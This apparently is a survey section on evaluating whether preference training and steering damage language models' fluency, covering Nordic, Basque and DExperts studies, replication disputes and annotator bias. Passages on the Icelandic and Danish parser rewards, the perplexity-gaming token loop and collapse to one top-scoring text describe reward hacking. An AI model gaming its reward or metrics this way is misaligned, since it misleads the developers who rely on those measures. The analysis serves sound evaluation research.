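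### Rewarding grammar in three Nordic languages

A more recent study, *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026), did compare models with their own starting points. It based the reward on a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Some parsers reject ungrammatical sentences. The language model wrote several continuations of a sentence fragment, and the reward combined the parser's result with a measure of vocabulary variety. The researchers then paired a high-scoring continuation with a low-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

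Native speakers saw a continuation from the base model and one from the optimised model in random order, and chose the better one or declared a tie. For Icelandic and Danish, they also rated each text's fluency and grammaticality from 1 to 5.

| | Icelandic | Danish | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-SW3, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-SW3, 1.3 billion parameters | NorMistral, 7 billion parameters |
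| Pairs of texts | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| Judgements per pair | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wins, ties and losses for the optimised model | 83, 25, 21 | 59, 46, 27 | 112, 80, 102 |
| Win rate without ties | 80% | 69% | 52% |
| Change in rated fluency | +0.51 | +0.50 | not rated |
| Change in rated grammaticality | +0.01 | +0.70 | not rated |

Asking which text is better usually measures much more than fluency, but in this study it measured little else because the continuations averaged only 10 to 16 words and left little content to judge. The separate ratings also point to a gain in fluency in both Icelandic and Danish. However, texts this short can't reveal problems that appear over several paragraphs, such as repetitive sentence patterns.

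The preferences in Icelandic and Danish are too large to be explained by repeated votes on the same texts. The Icelandic result would remain significant even if the three annotators of each pair had always voted alike. Danish annotators agreed very little (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12), so their votes on the same pair were nearly independent. Correcting for the small correlation between them gives a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.002. Because there were so few annotators, the results are stronger evidence that the preferences would hold for new texts than that they would hold for new readers.

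Length doesn't seem to explain the preference either. The optimised models' continuations were three or four words longer on average. But when the optimised model's text was the same length as the base model's or shorter, it still won 77% of the Icelandic judgements that had a winner and 76% of the Danish ones. These figures come from 19 Icelandic pairs and 14 Danish pairs.

The Icelandic ratings are odd because the reward was mainly for grammar, yet readers saw almost no improvement in grammar. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore rely on parsers for their claim about Icelandic grammar. Readers may have noticed the change in other ways. In one example, the base model added only a compound noun that repeated the root of a word in the prompt, while the optimised model completed the sentence sensibly. A reader could call the base model's continuation grammatical but not fluent.

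The Norwegian result is harder to interpret. The optimised model won 112 judgements and lost 102, so there was no sign of harm. If the votes were independent, the upper bound on the base model's win rate, excluding ties, would be about 53%, low enough to establish non-inferiority with a 5-point margin. If votes on the same pair were as strongly correlated as in the invented study, the bound would be about 56%, which is too high.

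The Norwegian test also used a different model and a different training procedure, which added extra supervised training before the preference training. When the researchers tried this step on the Norwegian version of GPT-SW3, it cut the share of texts that passed the parser from 94.5% to 69.5% or less. The human result therefore can't confirm or refute the gains measured with the parsers for GPT-SW3 in Norwegian.

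### Overall preference in Basque

The largest of these studies by number of participants took place in the Basque Country. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach Basque to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta trained mostly on English. They tried 17 combinations of starting model and training data. They also invited the public to enter prompts and compare answers from unnamed models, and about 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons in 14 days.

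Participants judged content and language separately, and could call a tie on either. If the two answers conflicted, a further question about overall quality decided the winner. This is a good way to collect evidence on fluency, because participants can reward a correct answer without calling it well written. But the main ranking uses the final choice, so it measures overall preference.

In that ranking, models trained on a large collection of Basque documents did much better than models that weren't. Among models with no other Basque in their training, the difference was more than 300 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. Models also did better when the training started from the chat version of Llama rather than the raw pretrained one.

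One person's taste was less likely to dominate the contest than a small study, because participants made fewer than eight comparisons each on average. A few people could still have made most of the comparisons, since Sainz and colleagues gave prizes for activity and had to ban people who voted carelessly to win them. Anyone who spoke Basque could take part, including non-native speakers, although most participants reported high or native proficiency.

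The study shows how to teach a model a language it barely knows. It does not show that post-training preserves fluency in a language the model already writes well, because the original Llama had seen little Basque and so had little fluency in it to lose.

### Post-training as a whole, and steering

Anand and colleagues had one person, an author of the paper, compare English text from before and after all of a model's post-training. The rater scored 60 pairs of texts for fluency and relevance from 1 to 5, with the models unlabelled. Only 20 of the pairs compared a post-trained model with its pretrained version. The post-trained models scored 0.86 points higher on fluency and 1.00 point higher on relevance.

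This is weak evidence that post-training improves fluency. The average of 20 differences between whole-number scores has to be a multiple of 0.05, so 0.86 can't have come from exactly 20 pairs. The paper gives no interval for the human scores. The rater may also have recognised which kind of model wrote a response, since the two kinds received different prompts and the rater was told that some responses begin in the middle of a sentence. A pretrained model that continues a passage is more likely to produce such a response, and the rater, as one of the authors, would know this. However, the rater was told not to guess, and to judge how much problems impede reading rather than how polished the text sounds.

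The comparison also combines the effects of all stages of post-training. One of the five post-trained models had received only supervised training on examples. The gain in fluency could have come entirely from supervised training, and later reinforcement learning could have added nothing or reduced the gain.

The same 60 pairs include a more direct test of steering. Anand and colleagues developed a method called PASTA that makes a post-trained model's writing less recognisable as AI-generated. They record the internal states of the pretrained and post-trained models, meaning the numbers inside the network, while each model writes. They average the difference between the two to get a single direction that separates them. As the post-trained model writes, the program removes the part of its internal state that lies along that direction.

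Here the steered model is compared, as it should be, with the same model without steering. On another 20 pairs, the rater scored the unsteered text 0.50 points higher on fluency and found no difference in relevance. A language model judge also scored the unsteered text higher on fluency, by 0.76 points. The steering was meant to make the text less like an AI's, but it also seems to have made it less fluent.

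Steering doesn't always make text worse. Readers noticed no significant loss of quality in the watermarking studies, where the intervention was designed to leave the text's style alone. The human evaluation of DExperts, the most prominent method for steering models away from toxic language, is relevant to whether such results repeat.

### What decides the direction

The text that a model learns to imitate has a large effect on its fluency. Samuel and colleagues translated the same English conversations into Norwegian with several programs and trained a model on each version. Their automatic fluency scores ranged from 85.7% with the best translation program to 68.2% with the smallest program. Even after reinforcement learning, a model first trained for one pass on translated conversations scored 91.0%, compared with 94.2% for a model first trained for one pass on English ones. According to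 Samuel and colleagues, Kunz's 2026 study of Swedish, *Preferences for idiomatic language are acquired slowly and forgotten quickly*, also found that training on machine-translated text caused a rapid loss of fluency. As its title indicates, the Swedish study is about which wording the models prefer, so it supports the Norwegian result but does not add a human comparison.

Learning from its own answers protects a model from other people's bad prose, but its writing can still get worse if the reward favours bad prose. The judge that supplies the reward can evidently recognise a good answer even in a language it writes poorly. Samuel and colleagues repeated their training with eight judges, whose own fluency scores in Norwegian ranged from 39% to 84%. The trained models all scored between 92% and 94%.

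A more important question is whether the model can raise its reward by writing worse. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues removed the vocabulary measure in Danish, so that the model trained on the parser's result alone. Its vocabulary became more repetitive, and the share of its texts that passed the parser fell from 69% to 61%. In Icelandic, they used the same reward with a method that scores new text at every training step. The share that passed the parser used in training rose by 12 percentage points, but the share that passed an independent parser fell by 4. Nobody showed these failed models' texts to readers, so the human results cover only the versions the researchers had reason to think were good.

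*NaturalFlow* (2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, which tends to leave awkward pauses. The researchers trained it on preferences for smoother output, and listeners found it more natural than the untuned system in 55% of responses and less natural in 34%. The researchers' method for selecting preference pairs guarded against reducing pauses by rushing. A version trained without that method learned to minimise silence and spoke unnaturally fast, and listeners preferred the full system to it by 68% to 24%.

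The amount of training also matters, and how much is safe varies. In Danish, each of four rounds of the parser training improved on the last. In Icelandic, a second round reduced the share of texts that passed the independent parser from 80% to 72%, below the base model's 76%. Anand and colleagues likewise found that removing more of their chosen direction made text harder to detect as AI-generated but increasingly damaged its fluency. A developer who looked only at the detector results would have kept going, so deciding when to stop requires a measure that the model isn't being trained to satisfy, and readers' judgements are the most direct one.

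Finally, the result depends on how well the comparison model writes. The small Nordic model that human judges found most improved made elementary mistakes before training, such as doubling an article or drifting from Danish into Swedish. The Norwegian model that showed no improvement already scored 4.7 out of 5 for grammaticality in a separate test, which left little room for improvement. In the 2017 news study, the model already wrote fairly readable summaries before training, so there was much more room for them to get worse.

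It is risky to apply the encouraging results to current chatbots, because most of the recent gains come from small models, languages with little training data, or comparisons with raw pretrained models. A strong English chat model already writes fluently, so another round of reinforcement learning will most likely leave its fluency unchanged or make it slightly worse. No recent study of training combines a comparison with the checkpoint just before it, a question that asks readers explicitly about fluency, and enough texts to detect a slight loss.

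## Whether a fluency comparison gives the same answer twice

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, but a second team that repeats a study will usually also use a different website and page layout. Teams at two universities repeated the fluency comparison from the DExperts study with the same texts and published their results in 2024. One team concluded that it could not reproduce the original result, and the other concluded that the evaluation was reproducible.

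### The original comparison

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steers GPT-2 away from toxic language using two further copies of the model, one trained on toxic online comments and the other on harmless ones. For each possible next word, it divides the harmless copy's probability by the toxic copy's, squares the result, and multiplies GPT-2's own probability by it. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

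Liu and colleagues compared the steered model with four others: GPT-2 without steering, GPT-2 after further pretraining on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web documents, and GPT-2 steered by two other methods, PPLM and GeDi. For each comparison, they took 120 random prompts and drew two pairs of continuations per prompt, which gave 240 pairs per comparison and 960 in all. No continuation was longer than 20 tokens, so many stopped in mid-sentence. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged every pair. They chose which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, and could answer "equal" to each question.

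On fluency, the workers preferred DExperts in 30% of judgements and unsteered GPT-2 in 30%, and called the two equal in 40%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the steered text was equally fluent. The sample was large enough to give this claim some support. If the 720 judgements were independent, the one-sided upper bound on GPT-2's win rate, excluding ties, would be about 54%, which would be just enough to establish non-inferiority with a 5-point margin.

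Perplexity, an automatic measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, gave the opposite result. It was 25 for GPT-2 and 32 for DExperts, and researchers often treat higher perplexity as lower fluency. But steering makes GPT-2 choose words it would otherwise avoid, and perplexity was calculated with a larger GPT-2, so the measure probably favoured unsteered text. Readers evidently didn't mind the less predictable words, at least across 20 tokens.

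### Two repetitions and two verdicts

Both repetitions belong to ReproHum, a project in which more than 20 laboratories repeat human evaluations of language technology. In its first round, missing details, flawed designs and unanswered queries often made repetition impossible. The teams repeated six evaluations and found major flaws in all of them. For the second round, the coordinators chose 16 studies and gave each to two institutions, which worked independently under common rules. The rules included recruiting participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, instead of Mechanical Turk.

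Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024) at Heriot-Watt University asked only the fluency question in *ReproHum #0927-03*. They divided the 960 items into 32 batches of 30 and had three people judge each batch, using 96 participants in total. González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024) at the University of Santiago de Compostela asked all three original questions, in random order, in *ReproHum #0927-3*. They used 30 questionnaires of 32 items and 90 participants, also with three people per item.

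The table gives the fluency results. Each group of three figures gives the percentages of judgements for DExperts, "equal" and the rival. The last column is the win rate of DExperts without ties, calculated from these percentages. For Heriot-Watt, it shows only the share preferring DExperts, which is the figure that Dinkar and colleagues tabulate.

| Rival | Original | Santiago | Heriot-Watt, DExperts only | Win rate without ties, original / Santiago |
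|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 35 / 32 / 33 | 39 | 50% / 51% |
| Further-pretrained GPT-2 | 26 / 39 / 35 | 30 / 29 / 41 | 42 | 43% / 42% |
| PPLM | 37 / 33 / 31 | 39 / 28 / 33 | 47 | 54% / 54% |
| GeDi | 36 / 35 / 28 | 36 / 29 / 35 | 45 | 56% / 51% |

Both teams measured the change with a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the results as a percentage of their mean, adjusted for small samples. With two results, it is almost exactly the difference between them divided by their average. Dinkar and colleagues report coefficients of 26.0, 46.9, 0.09 and 0.08 for the four rivals, in the order of the table. The last two look like standard deviations that were not converted to percentages. The formula that reproduces the first two gives about 24 and 22 for the others. Their share for DExperts therefore changed substantially against every rival,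 and most against the further-pretrained model.

In Santiago, the corresponding coefficients were 15, 14, 5 and 0. González-Corbelle and colleagues found no major difference from the original and considered the evaluation reproducible. But neither paper gives a threshold above which a result has failed to repeat. The coefficient is also a poor guide, because the same change in percentage points gives a larger coefficient when the percentages are lower. A nine-point rise from 30% to 39% gives a coefficient of 26, while one from 11% to 20%, which also occurs in the Santiago data, gives 58.

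Dinkar and colleagues at Heriot-Watt based their verdict partly on a rank correlation. They ordered the rivals by how often readers preferred DExperts to them, and treated the correlation of 0.8 with the original order (p = 0.2) as a failure to reproduce the result. With only four rivals, however, a non-significant correlation is hardly evidence that the result has changed. There are 24 possible orders, and a perfect reversal would be as surprising as a perfect match, so even identical orders, like those in Santiago and the original study, have an exact two-sided p-value of 0.083.

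### How much of the change was in the ties

When comparing DExperts with GPT-2, readers in Santiago answered "equal" less often than the original workers did, and so preferred each model more often. With ties excluded, the win rate of DExperts changed by less than two percentage points against three of its four rivals. Against GeDi it fell from 56% to 51%, a change that sampling error alone could easily explain.

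In the Santiago team's own summary, DExperts outperforms GPT-2 on fluency by two percentage points. The 95% interval extends about six points either side, so this result is consistent with the original finding of no detectable difference. The two studies' agreement about the further-pretrained model is more interesting. The original workers preferred its text to that of DExperts by 35% to 26%, and the Santiago participants preferred it by 41% to 30%. Both differences are about three standard errors or more if the judgements are independent.

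The toxicity results repeated less well, although reducing toxicity was the purpose of the method. DExperts' lead over GPT-2 as the less toxic system fell from 10 points to 5. DExperts had also led the further-pretrained model by 18% to 15%, but in Santiago it trailed by 17% to 25%. This reversal is too large to be sampling error, unless a few workers made most of the original judgements.

The rise in the Heriot-Watt shares is harder to interpret, because participants there also answered "equal" less often than the original workers. DExperts' 39% share against GPT-2 would be consistent with no change in preference if ties had fallen from 40% to 22%, because GPT-2 would then also have 39%. Against PPLM and GeDi, the original win rates would be unchanged if ties had fallen to about 14% and 20%. These falls are large but plausible. Against the further-pretrained model, ties would have had to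 disappear almost completely, since DExperts originally won only 43% of the judgements that had a winner. Readers' preferences must have changed as well in that comparison, so the two repetitions really conflict there.

### More raters, the same raters again, and a new definition

Dinkar and colleagues ran three further experiments on the two batches with the highest annotator agreement and the two with the lowest. Across all 32 batches, Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.13.

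They first recruited 17 more people per batch, which brought the number of judgements on each item to 20.

| Batch | Alpha, three raters | Alpha, 20 raters | Alpha, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 21 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With 20 raters, the differences between batches mostly disappeared. Batch 13, which had the lowest agreement of all 32, ended up above batch 21, which had the highest. The extreme values came from having only three raters per batch, so a team shouldn't drop or rewrite items because three annotators disagreed about them.

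The extra raters changed the result of every comparison between systems and reversed one of them. The further-pretrained model went from less fluent than DExperts to more fluent, as in the original study and in Santiago. Four batches contain 120 items, or about 30 per rival if the rivals were evenly spread. With three raters, that gives only about 90 judgements per comparison. The difference between the two systems' shares then has a standard error of about nine points, so a reversal is unsurprising.

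Dinkar and colleagues conclude that the original study collected too few ratings for meaningful comparisons. This is a fair criticism of claims about single items, but it is less convincing for the overall comparisons. Each rival had 720 judgements in those, and the Santiago team obtained nearly the same win rates from the same number of judgements.

For the next experiment, the team invited the 12 original participants from these batches to repeat the task after about a month. Seven did, and the agreement between their first and second answers had an alpha of 0.46. If they used the three answers about as often as the Santiago participants did, they repeated their own answer roughly 64% of the time. On the same assumption, two different people, whose answers agreed with an alpha of 0.13, gave the same answer about 42% of the time.

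Roughly an eighth of the variation in the answers was shared across readers. About another third was stable for each person but not shared, and more than half was not stable even for the same person. Seven people are too few for exact figures, and the stable part may include habits unrelated to the texts, such as favouring the left-hand side. Still, the difference between 0.46 and 0.13 suggests that guessing was not the only cause of the low agreement. People seem to have had their own ideas of which text was more fluent and to have applied them with moderate consistency.

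The original instructions may have encouraged this, because they defined a fluent sentence as grammatically correct and coherent. In one worked example, the prompt described a man called Miller whom police had stopped for speeding. In one continuation he threatened a motorist, and in the other he told officers that he was a Star Wars fan. The instructions marked the second as more fluent because it was more coherent. Dinkar and colleagues reasonably object that neither continuation is perfectly coherent and that the threat is more relevant to the prompt. An annotator who learned from this example would be judging whether a story makes sense, which goes beyond this report's definition of fluency.

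In the last experiment, they therefore replaced the definition. The new one asked participants to judge whether a continuation was grammatical, well-formed English or "just gibberish", and to mark down repetition and word salad. The team also removed two of the three worked examples, including the one about Miller. Agreement rose in the two batches where it had been lowest and fell in the two where it had been highest, which is what we would expect if the definition made no difference and the earlier extremes were due to chance. Average agreement was 0.16, the same as with 20 raters and the old definition. An experiment this small could easily have missed a change in agreement of 0.1 in either direction, so the result doesn't show that wording is unimportant. Participants again chose "equal" less often than the original workers had, so the old definition probably didn't cause the original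 study's many ties.

### Separating the explanations

Sampling error can account for the remaining differences between the original fluency win rates and those from Santiago, but not easily for the Heriot-Watt result against the further-pretrained model. At Heriot-Watt, 42% preferred DExperts, compared with 30% in Santiago. That difference is more than three standard errors, even after a moderate allowance for correlation between each participant's answers. Both teams used the same texts, so the choice of texts can't explain it either.

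The difference between the original result and the Heriot-Watt one could more easily be due to chance if few people made the original judgements. Dinkar and colleagues didn't know how many people did, but they learned that Liu and colleagues had recruited workers who had proved reliable in their group's earlier studies, which could mean a small pool. If ten people had made all the original judgements, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the original 30% against GPT-2 would rise from 1.7 percentage points to nearly 5, and an increase to 39% could plausibly be due to chance. The increase from 26% to 42% against the further-pretrained model would still be about three standard errors.

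The fall in ties occurred in both repetitions, so its cause is probably something they shared. Both recruited strangers on Prolific, whereas the original study used Mechanical Turk workers known to the researchers. The Mechanical Turk workers could also judge as many or as few items as they liked, while those on Prolific had to finish a batch of about 30 to be paid. The data can't separate the effects of these changes, but they do count against the idea that the new participants just disliked answering "equal". The same people in Santiago gave that answer less often than the original workers on fluency (30% against 37%) and toxicity (58% against 66%), but almost as often on topicality (39% against 40%).

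Both repetitions recruited through Prolific, so their disagreement must have a different cause. One obvious difference is that the Heriot-Watt participants answered only one question, but this doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. With nowhere else to express a dislike of toxic or irrelevant text, they might have counted it against the text's fluency. DExperts should then have done worse against the further-pretrained model, which Santiago participants found both less toxic and more topical. Instead, DExperts gained most in that comparison.

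The interface is a more likely explanation, though the evidence is indirect. The Heriot-Watt team used Microsoft Forms, which limited how they could present the information, and the Santiago team used Qualtrics. DExperts' share rose against every rival, as it would have if its text had appeared more often on the side that participants favoured. Readers can't check this because the Heriot-Watt paper doesn't report which side each system's text appeared on. They also can't rule out an error in processing the answers, and the mistake in the table of coefficients shows that such errors happen.

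### Other repetitions of fluency judgements

Another ReproHum study had a similar result. *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) repeated fluency ratings that August and colleagues had collected in 2022 for scientific definitions written by three systems. The new ratings were lower, but the three systems compared with each other much as before. Agreement between annotators was also lower than in the original, and their feedback suggested that the concept they were rating was ambiguous. Because these annotators gave scores, stricter raters would be enough to lower the ratings uniformly.

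Fluency judgements may also be harder to reproduce than more factual ones. González-Corbelle and colleagues cite a 2021 repetition of tests on a program that writes football reports biased towards one team. Readers' identification of the bias was reproduced well, but their ratings of clarity and fluency were reproduced less well.

### What would make a repetition decisive

The individual answers from all three studies, with annotator numbers and the position of each text, would resolve much of the uncertainty about DExperts. According to Dinkar and colleagues, the original responses are publicly available, but the project did not give them to the teams. Comparing the answers item by item would also show whether the Heriot-Watt participants disagreed with the others about many texts or only a few.

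Further repetitions by outside teams would not separate the causes if each team again changed the website, participants and layout together. A better design would randomly assign participants to different versions of the task within one study. Half could see the old definition and half the new one, and half of each group could answer only the fluency question while the rest answered all three. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would then come from the wording or the number of questions. The team should also run one version twice, unchanged, to measure how much results vary when only the individual participants differ.

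The teams also need to decide in advance how much the win rate can change and still count as the same answer. For each rival, a study the size of the original has about 500 judgements that pick a winner. Two such studies can reliably show only that their win rates agree to within about 10 percentage points, even if the true win rates are the same and all the judgements are independent. Showing agreement to within 5 points would take nearly 2,200 such judgements per rival in each study.

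## What a fluency preference leaves out

A fluency comparison can be large, correctly analysed and repeatable and still miss damage to a model's writing. If a confident tone sways every annotator in the same direction, a second study with new annotators will repeat the error. Other kinds of damage never show up in a single pair of texts, however carefully annotators read them.

### Annotators may judge something else

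Hosking and colleagues tested whether a text's tone affects which errors people notice. They put hidden instructions before the prompts, telling the models to answer authoritatively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals to answer.

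| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

Crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found more in the authoritative ones. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction, too few to establish that tone changes the true error rate. But in the authoritative answers, crowdworkers marked factual errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, a gap too large to be due to chance.

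Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether people reward an assertive tone or whether better answers just sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too. If preference training does make models more assertive, the base and optimised models will differ in tone on nearly every item, and randomising the order of the texts can't correct for that.

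This experiment doesn't show that assertive text seems more fluent. The researchers left out grammar and spelling errors because they were so rare. Repetition is the closest the experiment comes to fluency, since repetitive text is tiresome to read. Crowdworkers noticed it less than the researchers did when the text was authoritative or complex, but the researchers' figures for those two conditions amount to only about six and nine texts. That is a reason to suspect that a polished manner can hide awkward writing, but not strong evidence of it.

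In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) examined which features predict people's overall preference between two summaries. They took judgements from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and had GPT-4 label each summary for features such as fluency, invented facts and whether it served the same purpose as the original post. When people preferred one summary, each feature found only in that summary counted as beating each feature found only in the other. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate a strength for each feature from these results.

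In 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, serving the same purpose as the post was the strongest predictor of which summary people preferred, and fluency ranked fourth. Fluency ranked third in another 2,058 Reddit pairs. In 1,254 pairs of news summaries, the strongest predictor was being among the longest quarter of summaries, and fluency was not in the top ten. These rankings are only a rough guide to what people value, because a summary with a given feature may have won because of its other features. Fluent summaries, for example, also tended to contain fewer invented or irrelevant facts.

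These results concern overall preference, so they don't show whether people who are asked about fluency still favour longer texts or a more assertive tone. A team can test the effect of tone by having other people rate how assertive each text is, then checking whether the win rate is similar among pairs with equal ratings. If it isn't, the team still has to decide whether the difference is a bias. Hedging every sentence can make a text harder to read, so a more assertive model may be more fluent, and adjusting for assertiveness would then remove part of a real improvement.

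### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model writes as well after optimisation as before, except that one output in 200 is now garbled. If a team tests it on 100 prompts, with one output for each, the probability that annotators see no garbled output is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%.

A larger sample makes it likely that somebody will see a garbled output, but such outputs still hardly change the win rate. The base model wins every comparison with a garbled text and half of the others, so its win rate is $0.005+0.995\times0.5$, or 50.25%. Detecting this difference with 90% power would take about 420,000 comparisons, and the optimised model would pass any non-inferiority test with a margin of a percentage point or more. A chatbot with this fault that answered a million questions a day would give about 5,000 garbled answers daily.

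The team should therefore count failures separately from preferences. If it reads $n$ outputs and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound $r$ on the failure rate satisfies $(1-r)^n=0.05$, which makes $r$ roughly $3/n$. A hundred outputs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 200 takes about 600.

Generating text takes little effort, so the team could produce 10,000 outputs from each model and use a program to search for repeated phrases, stray symbols and sudden changes of language. If the optimised model fails once in 200 outputs, about 50 of its texts would be garbled. People would then need to read the flagged texts and a random sample of the rest, because the program will miss some failures. This sample has to be large. If people read 500 unflagged texts and find nothing wrong, the program could still be missing failures in up to 0.6%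 of outputs, more than the 0.5% failure rate in this example. Finding nothing wrong in 3,000 would lower that bound to 0.1%.

Fluency judgements also depend on the prompts and the length of the texts. A model that starts to loop after 300 words will look normal if annotators see only its opening sentences, and one that breaks down only in long conversations will pass any test that uses only single questions.

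### Sameness across outputs

Suppose people ask a model for 100 letters of condolence. Before optimisation, it writes 100 different letters, some of them slightly clumsy. Afterwards, it writes the same graceful letter every time and changes only the names. An annotator who sees one letter from each version will usually prefer the graceful one, so the optimised model wins most of the 100 comparisons, although anyone who read two of its letters would notice that they were the same.

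Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, give a short proof that any method of judging texts one at a time has this weakness. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that a model writes text $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the score that $x$ receives. In a pairwise study, $s(x)$ is the chance that $x$ beats a text by the base model. The model's average score is

$$\sum_x G(x)\,s(x)\;\le\;\max_x s(x),$$

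because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. A model reaches this maximum by always writing the top-scoring text. The argument is the same as the one Korbak and colleagues made about training for the highest reward, with the annotators' preference in place of the reward.

Someone who judges 100 pairs may begin to recognise habits that one model repeats, but they can't report them if they are asked only which text is more fluent. The repetition is harder to notice when many annotators each judge a few items, which is the design that measures the win rate most precisely.

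Diffusion language models refine all the words of a text together over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Franca and Tong measured how similar each model's outputs were to one another using Self-BLEU, which is based on how many short word sequences an output shares with the others and reaches 1 when all the outputs are identical. Real web text scored 0.05. CoBit-M's outputs became more alike as the number of refinement steps increased, and its Self-BLEU reached 0.545 at 256 steps. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model from Nvidia, still ranked CoBit-M third of the twelve trained models when it compared texts in pairs.

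In that case the sameness came from the extra refinement steps, not from preference training. This example shows that a pairwise judge can overlook a severe loss of variety, but not how often optimisation causes one. Korbak and colleagues cite studies closer to that question, which found reduced diversity after reinforcement learning.

To check for lost variety, a team can generate several texts per prompt from each model, using the same number for each, and compare the word overlap within each set. Stories can have the same plot without sharing many words, so the team should also show readers a set of five texts from each model and ask which set is more repetitive. Fluency, as defined here, is a quality of a single text, so a model can lose variety without losing fluency. A developer must therefore check both before reporting that optimisation left the writing unharmed.

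### Taste in fluent text

Most readers will agree about which of two texts is more fluent when only one contains a grammatical error. When both are grammatical and clear, some people will choose the style they like better rather than declare a tie. A win rate of 55% could then reflect a taste for shorter sentences, even if nobody found the other text hard to read. Taste can also hide a loss in fluency, if readers like an optimised model's livelier style enough to forgive a few more awkward phrases.

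*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled pairs of texts that differ mainly in such qualities. Twenty language models wrote responses to creative tasks in 51 categories. The researchers removed the responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, about 15% of the total. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

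Ying and colleagues tested whether automatic judges would choose the same text as the annotators. Standard reward models, which read a text and output a single number, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues contrast this with reward models' accuracy of about 95% on RewardBench, a test that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. They conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect objective errors.

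The average doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It covers only four reward models, one of which Nvidia built for mathematics. Two of the four have the same English average and identical scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Another was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, which is far above chance for a sample of 1,200. The 95% comes from different texts, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure only the effect of removing errors. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding did better, averaging about 65%, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English.

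Models can predict some literary taste. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,480 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, each pair responding to the same prompt, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. The best general language model agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and reward models trained on older stories from the same forum reached 78%. But the best reward model scored only between 47% and 67% on five other sets of writing comparisons, so it had partly learned one community's preferences. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that the winning stories tended to have a twist or a good joke, and that grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing ones.

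Neither benchmark includes fluency judgements, so neither shows how much taste affects them. A team can get some idea by asking annotators to mark the words that made the losing text less fluent. Annotators who mark a missing article or a sentence they had to read twice are judging fluency, while those who mark nothing, or half the text, are more likely to be expressing a taste.

### Perplexity as a substitute

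Developers would like to replace annotators with an automatic score, and a common choice is perplexity, often calculated with a version of GPT-2. Franca and Tong showed how badly this can fail. They wrote a program that lists the 400 most common tokens on the web in order of frequency and then repeats the list, so every output begins with a comma followed by "the". Its perplexity was 19.6, better than all but one of the trained models, but Nemotron ranked it last of the 17 sources it compared.

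The next table shows some of the results. The ratings come from pairwise wins, as in chess, and each judge's ratings have their own scale.

| Source of text | Perplexity (lower is more predictable) | Nemotron's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 2553 | 1555 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Common tokens in a loop | 19.6 | 679 | not rated |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2026 | 1594 |
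| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1817 | 1628 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 1681 | 1511 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 1505 | 1406 |

The loop scores well probably because the scoring model has already seen the whole list by the time it begins again. There is also a more general reason why perplexity misleads. If a model $G$ writes texts of $L$ tokens and a model $R$ scores them, then

$$\log(\text{perplexity})=\frac{H(G)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)}{L}.$$

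The entropy $H(G)$ measures how varied the model's texts are, and the KL divergence measures how far its probabilities are from the scoring model's. Perplexity falls if those probabilities move closer to the scoring model's, but also if the texts become less varied. It is lowest for a model that always generates the scoring model's most probable text. Optimisation often reduces variety, so it can improve perplexity without making any text more fluent.

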